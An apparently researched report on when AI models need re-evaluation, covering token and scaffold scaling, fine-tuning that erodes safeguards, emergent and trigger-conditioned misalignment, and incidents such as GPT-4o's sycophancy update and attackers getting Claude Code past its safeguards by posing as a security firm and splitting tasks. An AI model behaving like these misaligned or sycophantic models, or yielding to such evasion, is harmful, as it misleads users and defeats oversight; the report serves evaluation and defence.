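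Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the token budgets that published evaluations normally use. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks this is because more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

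Telling a model whether its answer is right is fair in a hacking test, because a real attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it would be too generous in a maths exam. The medical result is a reason not to apply the hacking figures to biology, although answering health questions also differs a lot from planning laboratory work. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and did not tailor scaffolds to each benchmark, so a determined tester could probably get better results.

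*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period. Before that point, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times more compute at the time of use to perform as well. At that rate, a token budget about seven times larger improves performance as much as a fourfold increase in training compute, which was Anthropic's old trigger for re-evaluation.

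### Newer scaffolds

The evidence on scaffolds suggests a much smaller effect. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with METR's own defaults, one of which is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Neither commercial scaffold seemed to do better than the defaults, with Claude Opus 4.5 or with GPT-5, which was then six months old.

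When METR updated its tests in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, a gain of 55% in six months, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to a new set of tasks and to random variation, so they are weak evidence that old results age quickly.

METR had also changed its testing software, including the scaffold. To check the effect of that change separately, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new set-ups. The table gives four of those comparisons alongside AISI's. For METR's models, the months run from the first published horizon to the January update.

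| Model | What changed | Earlier result | Later result | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model (AISI, 80% horizon) | Tokens, from 2.5 to 50 million | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | None |
| Best current models (AISI, 80% horizon) | Tokens, from 2.5 to 50 million | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (METR, 50% horizon) | Test software and scaffold | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 10 |
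| o3 (METR, 50% horizon) | Test software and scaffold | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (METR, 50% horizon) | Test software and scaffold | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (METR, 50% horizon) | Test software and scaffold | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 34% with the new set-up, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Only o3 and the older GPT-4o showed statistically significant differences, and both did better with the old set-up. A newer scaffold can therefore make a model look weaker, so a tester with two valid results should rely on the higher one.

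METR was moving to a standard framework rather than trying to get the highest possible score, and its old scaffolds were already reasonable. A better scaffold would raise scores more for a model first tested with a poor one. The evidence on multi-agent scaffolds is mostly anecdotal. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a Planned Obsolescence post by METR's Ajeya Cotra, describes agents that built a web browser and a C compiler, which was more than their measured time horizons had suggested they could do. Without a test of the same model working alone on the same project, it's hard to know how much the scaffold contributed.

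### The pace of new models

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks double about every 3.6 months, which means they roughly triple in six months and grow tenfold in a year. This rate describes a succession of different models, so it doesn't measure how fast an old evaluation result goes out of date. If GPT-5's horizon had grown at that rate with the same weights, it would have gone from 214 minutes to more than 11 hours in its first six months, but METR found no gain when it tested commercial scaffolds.

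A new model benefits from more training, better data and better algorithms, as well as from what testers have learned about scaffolds and prompts. An old model can gain only from what testers have learned, and it may gain less from that than a new model does, because newer models improve more when given extra tokens. As an example of what new weights can do, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run.

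The 3.6-month figure is right for estimating when some new model might reach a threshold. A developer that applied it to a fixed model would usually test too often, which wastes experts' time but is fairly safe.

Estimates of doubling time also depend on how capability is measured. AISI's trend for hacking was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, and when METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The time horizons of individual models were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

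Some doublings of a model's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A weak model that doubles its horizon from 5 minutes to 10 may have improved very little.

### When an old model can still jump

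An old model is most likely to surprise people if its first testers stopped too early. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded only failures. AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it takes a person. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking, those tasks may matter most for risk.

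Falling token prices can have a similar effect without any new method. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. As tokens get cheaper, more attackers can afford the token budgets at which a model becomes dangerous.

A new method can also give a model something it lacked, such as a way to keep track of a long task. Davidson and colleagues note that many methods work only on models that are large enough. A model released a few months ago is therefore more likely to improve sharply with a new method than one released several years ago.

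Fine-tuning lets an old model benefit from the progress of new ones. In the 2023 survey, training a small model on a larger model's explanations improved it about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, for about 2.5% of the original training cost. As the best models improve, their outputs could become more useful for training older ones. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't stop people from training them further.

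### Keeping a reference set

A developer can find out whether a new method matters without repeating a full assessment. It needs a reference set, a fixed collection of tasks to run on the old model whenever a promising method appears.

1. Choose the tasks during the full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate with broader capabilities, still distinguish between strong models and don't depend on one way of phrasing the question. The set should include long tasks and plenty that the model fails or solves only sometimes, since tasks that it always solves can't show a gain.
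2. Save everything needed to repeat the test, including the weights, prompts, scaffold, tools, token limit and grading method. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because some were no longer available. Run the set at several token budgets and record whether the score was still rising at the largest one.
3. When a new method appears, adjust it on a few separate practice tasks, as METR does. Then run the old and new methods side by side on the reference set, with the same weights and token budget, and repeat with a larger budget. METR makes six runs per task. Comparing the new score with one from last year's records would mix the method's effect with any changes in the tasks or software.
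4. Read the transcripts before accepting the result. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that turned up refusals and faulty use of tools. Either can hide a real gain, and cheating can create a false one.
5. Compare the gain with a limit set in advance, and start a full assessment if the gain exceeds it.

The limit that triggers a new full assessment should depend on the safety margin. Suppose a model had a time horizon of one hour at its last full assessment, and the developer considers eight hours dangerous, a margin of three doublings. The developer might set the limit at half that margin, or 1.5 doublings, which is a horizon of about 2 hours 50 minutes. Choosing half is a judgement, but it leaves some room for another improvement during the full assessment. A sixfold gain like the one AISI measured would exceed this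 limit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34% gain would not.

The developer should measure gains from the last full assessment rather than the last rerun, or several small improvements could use up the margin without triggering another full assessment. It should compare the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range with the limit. If the range is so wide that every rerun would lead to a full assessment, the reference set needs more tasks or more runs. A model that completes a task experts chose beforehand as a warning sign should get a full assessment whatever its average score.

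Running each of 50 reference tasks six times with the old methods and six times with the new takes 600 runs, which would cost about $6,000 at AISI's average of $10 per run. But Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a project that spent $46,000 on 242 agent evaluations, or about $190 each, and reports that the cost of a single benchmark can differ a thousandfold depending on the model, scaffold and token budget. Staff time may be a tighter limit than money. METR's runs should take about a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks for cheating usually stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks.

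## Which changes to a model call for new tests

Better evaluation methods can overturn earlier findings about an unchanged model, but deployed models also change often. Developers retrain them, customers fine-tune them on their own data, engineers compress them to save money, and product teams rewrite system prompts and add tools. Many of these changes don't need a full assessment.

How much testing a change needs depends mainly on whether it alters the weights and whether the developer can undo it. Training on one subject can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, so tests after a change to the weights have to cover more than what the change was meant to affect. A new tool or system prompt doesn't alter the weights, so testers can concentrate on what the tool lets the model do or what behavior the prompt might bring out. Weights released for download need more testing beforehand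 because the company can't withdraw copies people already have. For a system prompt, which a company can withdraw in minutes, a light check beforehand and monitoring afterwards may be enough.

These are reasonable defaults:

| Change | What it can alter | Tests to repeat | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer updates the weights | Capabilities, propensities and safeguards | Light check of all three, then a full assessment if it finds a meaningful gain or a new problem | Before release |
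| Customer fine-tunes the model | Refusals, and behaviour far from the customer's task | Safeguard and propensity tests, including prompts that resemble the training data; capability tests if the data covers a dangerous field | Before the customer's version goes live |
| Distillation into another model | Everything, since the result is a new model | Full assessment, or a light check if the new model is clearly weaker than one already assessed | Before release |
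| Quantization | Accuracy, and perhaps refusals at very low precision | Short capability and safeguard tests | Before the switch |
| System-prompt edit | Tone, refusals, and behaviour that earlier prompts did not bring out | Safeguard and propensity tests with the new prompt | Light check before, monitoring after |
| New tool | What the system can do | Capability tests in fields where the tool might help, and safeguard tests with the tool switched on | Before launch |
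| Persistent memory | Behaviour that builds up over many sessions | Long tests with a full memory as well as an empty one | Before launch, then on samples from real use |
| Learning during use | Everything, a little at a time | The same tests on regular snapshots | Before launch and continually after |
| Publication of the weights | Anything that outsiders choose to train | Full assessment of versions fine-tuned to do harm | Before release, because there is no recall |

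The developer should measure changes against the last full assessment, as with gains from new methods. A change that looks minor can also meet a legal test for material change.

### Weaker safeguards after fine-tuning

Early evidence showed that fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and tested it on 330 harmful instructions. It received the worst possible harmfulness score on 91.8% of them, up from 1.8% before training. Ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make it comply with nearly any harmful request. When they instead trained it on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, it received the worst score on 31.8% of the instructions. Mixing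 1,000 safety examples into the training data lowered that figure only to 22.1%.

These numbers are now largely outdated. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on similar harmless data through OpenAI's service, and the model became safer than before (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). They think OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. A customer's result may therefore depend as much on the fine-tuning service as on the model.

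The main experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, so no company could intervene. The researchers trained each model on two harmless datasets, repeating every run with five random seeds (starting numbers that determine such things as the order of the training examples). They saved the model after each of five passes through the data and sent the saved versions 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on the human-written datasets raised the share of requests fulfilled in every case. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests depending only on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

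A customer who reruns last month's fine-tuning on the same data can't assume the new model will get the same safety score. A difference of a few points between two versions may also be due to chance, which the tester can't rule out without repeating both the training and the test.

The Llama model was much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on human-written answers to the same questions. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mostly from the novelty of the data and little from the mechanics of fine-tuning. If that holds for larger models, fine-tuning on data very unlike the model's usual output calls for more testing, even if every example is harmless.

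The same group later found more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension, then tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety generally worsened in the first two training passes and then recovered, and by the end only the smallest model had become more harmful on average. Part of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions had started replying to unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the AI judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. A person reading the replies would have seen that the models were malfunctioning rather than dangerous.

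These studies give a customer little reason to rely on the base model's refusal scores. Its capability results are probably safer to reuse after a small fine-tune on harmless data, since a few thousand ordinary examples are unlikely to teach a model to design a pathogen. This does not hold when the training data comes from a dangerous field.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that refusal tests don't measure. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported one such change in February 2025 (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that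 AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Two control experiments help explain the effect. Models trained on secure code stayed normal. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed normal on these questions if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up an apparent intent to harm from the training data and applies it elsewhere. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

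These models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a company that repeated only its refusal tests after fine-tuning would have seen them pass.

Later work has confirmed that the effect exists but has not shown that it is common. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, using 240 prompts and two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both seeds. They were the only instruction-tuned open models tested with more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the widely cited 20% rate comes from questions Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

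*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of training data, covering eight open models and 13 datasets. It measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (as bad as possible). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to model size. This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the largest model tested had only 70 billion parameters.

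Both ends of that range need some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability benchmarks, so some of its bad answers may come from reduced capability. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched, and another method might affect it more. Each figure also rests on one training run per dataset, which is weak evidence given how much results varied with the random seed in Fraser and colleagues' work. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that the effect is highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Once they controlled for answer length, the rapid recovery after corrective training reported in earlier work largely disappeared.

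Nobody can yet predict from a model and a dataset whether fine-tuning will produce a safe model. Testing the fine-tuned version is the only reliable way to find out, and a clean result for one model is weak evidence that the same data is safe to use with another.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues doubt it, because their Qwen model kept improving at the coding task after misbehaviour had begun to rise. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before any significant misbehaviour appeared. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't inspect intermediate versions, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour and kept nearly all of the skill. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn most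 of a task early and still improve later. A developer should save several versions during training and test earlier ones as well as the last.

### Tests that a fine-tuned model can pass

Even a test for broad misbehaviour can miss it. Domingues and colleagues also asked their models the eight standard questions. Insecure code produced an average misbehaviour rate of 0.00 on those questions across the eight models, although the longer test detected a clear shift towards discrimination.

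Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe a more troubling case, in which a model passes the standard test but misbehaves when prompts resemble its training data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they added a system prompt that asked for each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look like the training data, the rate rose to 25%.

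Another of their datasets had poisonous ingredients in its fish recipes and ordinary ones in the rest. GPT-4o trained on it behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was for fishing. Even after extra training on 10,000 examples of harmless chat, models trained on insecure code could still look fine on standard questions but misbehave when a prompt hinted at code.

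These set-ups are artificial, and most customers won't train on poisoned recipes. But real training data often contains some bad examples among many good ones, which is what hid the problem here. A customer should write some test prompts in the format and subject of its own training data. The developer of the base model can't write these prompts in advance because it doesn't know what the data will be, but it can require the test before its fine-tuning service hands over the new version.

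### Distillation and quantization

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper models. The teacher's assessment may not cover the student, even if the student seems to be only a weaker copy.

A model trained on another model's outputs needs new propensity and capability tests. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a paper in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but training a second model, the student, on the rest could still make it misaligned. Inspecting or filtering the training data therefore can't replace propensity tests on the student. The student's earlier capability results don't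 carry over either, because training on a stronger model's explanations can greatly improve a small model, as the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues found.

Quantization stores the weights with less precise numbers so that the model needs less memory. There is little evidence on how this affects safety. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kumar and colleagues in which models with 2-bit weights were more vulnerable than models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. This evidence justifies a short safeguard test before switching, and a longer one at very low precision, but not a full assessment each time. The assessment should record the precision of the version tested.

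### System prompts and tools

Editing a system prompt requires no model training and often no specialist, so a testing process built around new versions of the weights can easily miss the change. Dubiński and colleagues' Python prompt contained nothing harmful, yet it exposed behaviour that had not appeared in answers to the standard questions. An ordinary model may have no comparable behaviour, but developers can run a light check of the new prompt while someone reviews the edit.

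The effect of a tool depends on what the model was missing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI model to use a web browser. In biology, most of the improvement came from the browser and from removing refusals. In hacking, the model didn't try to browse on 74% of tasks, and what it found helped only 4% of the time. A developer adding a search tool to a model would therefore have good reason to repeat the biology tests and less reason to repeat the hacking ones, though the opposite might be true for a tool that runs code.

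Customers also connect tools that the developer never sees. The European Commission's chapter asks companies to consider any other software they can reasonably foresee people integrating the model into. The simplest way to do this is to run the original full assessment with a wide range of tools. The model then needs new capability tests only if a customer connects a tool that offers something those tools did not.

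### Memory and learning during use

An evaluation assumes that there is a fixed thing to evaluate. Persistent memory weakens that assumption, and learning during use removes it.

A system with persistent memory saves notes from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, without changing the weights. Testers normally start with an empty memory, but a user after six months has a long record of preferences, instructions and past exceptions. Each user therefore has a slightly different system, and none quite matches the one the testers used. Testers can reduce this difference by first filling the memory with realistic or hostile material. If something harmful gets into a user's memory, the company can at least find the entry and delete it.

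Continual learning changes a model's weights as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies users. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason, so it gradually refuses less. Nobody attacks it or decides to change it, and there is no release date to prompt a new test. Harmful patterns are also much harder to remove from weights than from a list of notes.

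This is an argument about how such systems would probably behave, not a measurement. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models.

One of its proposals is a drift bound, a limit on how much the model may change from the version that testers assessed. Exceeding the limit would automatically trigger re-evaluation. Choosing what to measure is hard, because a model's style could change a lot without creating any new danger, while a small change to its weights could affect the few answers that matter most. A sensible bound would therefore combine a general measure of change with direct tests of refusals and dangerous abilities.

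The Initiative also worries that a model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Developers can largely avoid this by testing a frozen copy, as long as they use nothing from the test in training. If every customer has a separately trained copy, developers would have to test a sample, starting with the copies that have changed most.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune a private copy, and the developer cannot see or recall it. The tests before release must therefore cover the versions that other people might make. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

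Wallace and colleagues acted as that malicious party for gpt-oss-120b. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computation but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it with a browser and specialist data for biology, and on 264 capture-the-flag challenges for hacking. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

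The biology scores rose substantially, but the model beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of four internal benchmarks, by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, the capability threshold for this decision. The hacking scores barely moved, and no version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model fell short of High in both fields, and OpenAI published the weights.

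The released model's own scores would have predicted the worst case fairly well in hacking but poorly in biology. Its safeguards would not have helped predict it, because further training removed them so easily. Developers of open models should therefore not use a model's refusals to justify releasing it.

This was a serious attempt to test the worst case, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training data limited. The hacking failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too soon. Better scaffolds and training methods may fix these problems, so even a worst-case result can go out of date. The developer can rerun the test a year later and warn people about the results, but it can't take the model back, so it needs a wider safety margin at release than it would for a model it controls.

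Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it added little to what attackers already had. They acknowledge that if every developer relies on such comparisons to show that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of individually acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable level of risk.

### How outsiders can detect an unannounced change

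Most customers reach a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the provider's computers and receive answers. They can't see the weights or the system around them, so they may not know when something changes. Sometimes the provider doesn't know either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that went undetected for weeks in 2025 while making Claude's answers worse.

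An outsider can look for changes to a model by sending it the same prompts every day and checking whether the answers differ from last month's by more than the usual variation. Some variation is normal when the model hasn't changed, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, answers can vary with the hardware and with the other requests the provider is processing at the same time.

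Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted source. This can be the original weights, if they are public, or the same API at an earlier date.
2. Collect the same number from the API today.
3. Score the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
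4. Calculate the distance between the two sets. This is the average similarity within the old set, plus the average within the new set, minus twice the average similarity between an old answer and a new one.
5. Shuffle the old and new answers together many times and recalculate. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed.

The distance between the old and new answers is close to zero if both sets come from the same model, because answers then vary as much within each set as between the two. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so in a typical case it missed the change about 23% of the time. Gao and colleagues also checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per check, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

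If the original weights are public, an alternative is the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the API. *DiFR* (2025) describes the test as ranking that answer against about 100 from a trusted local copy. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several tokens. The test averages these over a number of requests and compares the averages with earlier ones. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. The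 test monitored 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 likely changes.

Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities. The 2026 method works without them. It finds prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely by sending random prompts three times each, with randomness at its lowest setting, and keeping those that get different replies. Even a tiny change to the model shifts the replies to such a prompt toward one of the tokens. Finding enough of these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that rely only on the model's answers.

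These tests can detect changes that a safety benchmark would miss. Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuning on code from the way a model continued passages of Wikipedia. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt ended with three made-up words. The model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without those words and 63.3% with them, so it would have looked nearly normal on a benchmark that didn't include them.

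But an alarm shows only that something has changed. The cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or new chips, and most such changes are probably harmless. A customer should respond to an alarm with a light check and ask the provider what changed.

### Changed behaviour and changed capability

The light check may then show that a score has changed without showing whether the model's abilities have. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to this kind of drift in 2023 with a paper on how ChatGPT's behaviour was changing over time. Repeating a benchmark, as they did, measures whether the model gives the expected answer in the expected form. A model can fail to do this because it has lost the ability, or because it now refuses, formats its answers differently or gives up sooner.

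On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version of OpenAI's open model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it did better than human experts. Some of that gain was new skill, but a tester who took the zero as a measure of the model's knowledge would have badly underestimated it. The single-letter answers that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found illustrate the opposite mistake, in which lost ability looked like a new willingness to do harm.

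When a score changes, testers should count refusals and unusable answers separately, then retry the failed tasks with different wording, a different answer format and more attempts. If the model can still do the tasks, its behaviour has changed rather than its capability. A drop in a dangerous-capability score justifies a longer wait before the next evaluation only after testers have done these checks, and preferably after they have also tested a version of the model trained not to refuse.

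## What past incidents show about timing

Several of the best-documented failures of deployed AI models lasted less than a week, so a full assessment every three or six months would almost certainly have missed them. Other faults lasted for months despite scheduled assessments. The companies and institutes involved have published enough detail to date most of these failures and to judge roughly what kind of test would have found each one.

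If a developer tests on fixed dates and a short fault is equally likely to start on any day, the chance that a test falls during the fault is the length of the fault divided by the time between tests. A five-day fault has about a 5% chance of overlapping with a test if tests run every three months, and about 3% if they run every six. To detect the fault, the test must also measure the behavior the fault affects, which the tests in several of these cases did not do.

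### OpenAI's sycophancy update, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

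OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had run its usual checks before release. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions before any user sees it, generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

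OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The fault, excessive agreement and praise, may even have improved the trial results, since people often enjoy both.

The cause was probably a combination of training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

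The company watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days.

Evaluating GPT-4o more often would have made little difference. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in just under a year, about one every ten weeks, so even quarterly assessments would have missed some of them. OpenAI tested the sycophantic update at the right time, immediately before release, but had no test for sycophancy. Its Preparedness Framework wouldn't have caught the problem either, because sycophancy isn't a gain in capability. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch.

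### Grok's public replies, May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. According to xAI, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 someone changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. Users noticed the same day, and the replies stopped within about a day. xAI said the change had bypassed its normal review. It promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

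Less than two months later, Grok failed again, this time for 16 hours. Late on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code around the bot but did not change the underlying language model. The update brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok picked up extremist views from users' posts and wrote antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler. xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. It switched off the bot's replies that afternoon and later removed the old code.

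A 16-hour fault has less than a 1% chance of overlapping with a quarterly test. A light check of each new prompt could have caught both failures, depending on what triggered the check and what it tested. In May, whoever changed the prompt bypassed the review, so a check that was part of the review would not have run. An hourly automated test of the live bot would not depend on staff following the rules. In July, the trouble came from hostile posts, so a tester who asked Grok only neutral questions might have seen nothing unusual.

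### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem on three overlapping faults that had made Claude's answers worse for some users. All three were in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
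- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally produced stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- Also from 25 August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chip. It mainly affected Claude Haiku 3.5, for which Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September.

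Anthropic began fixing the routing error on 4 September, but the fix took about two more weeks to reach every platform.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints. It began investigating when reports increased in late August. Its own evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The reports also seemed to contradict each other because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

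The routing error lasted about a month before the first fix, so a quarterly test would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of overlapping with it, and a six-monthly test about one in six. But a test that overlapped might still have missed it. Gao and colleagues' change-detection test, for example, collects 250 new answers. About two of them would have come from the wrong servers in early August, far too few to stand out, compared with about 40 in the worst hour.

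Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. This is better than shortening the interval between evaluations, because an evaluation on a separate research server would not have encountered the routing error, however often it ran.

### The espionage campaign reported in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's November report, the group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a small number. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few important decisions. Anthropic banned accounts and notified victims while it spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign.

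The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and they split the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude had new users and a new scaffold that they had built around it, but the model itself had not changed.

No scheduled test could have revealed the campaign, because evaluations test the model and don't monitor its customers. But a good safeguard test might have found the weakness beforehand if testers had posed as a security firm and broken an attack into innocent-looking steps. The discovery also gave Anthropic a strong reason to re-evaluate the model. Real attackers had shown what a determined user could get from Claude, so Anthropic could repeat its safeguard tests with the same cover story and its capability tests with a similar scaffold.

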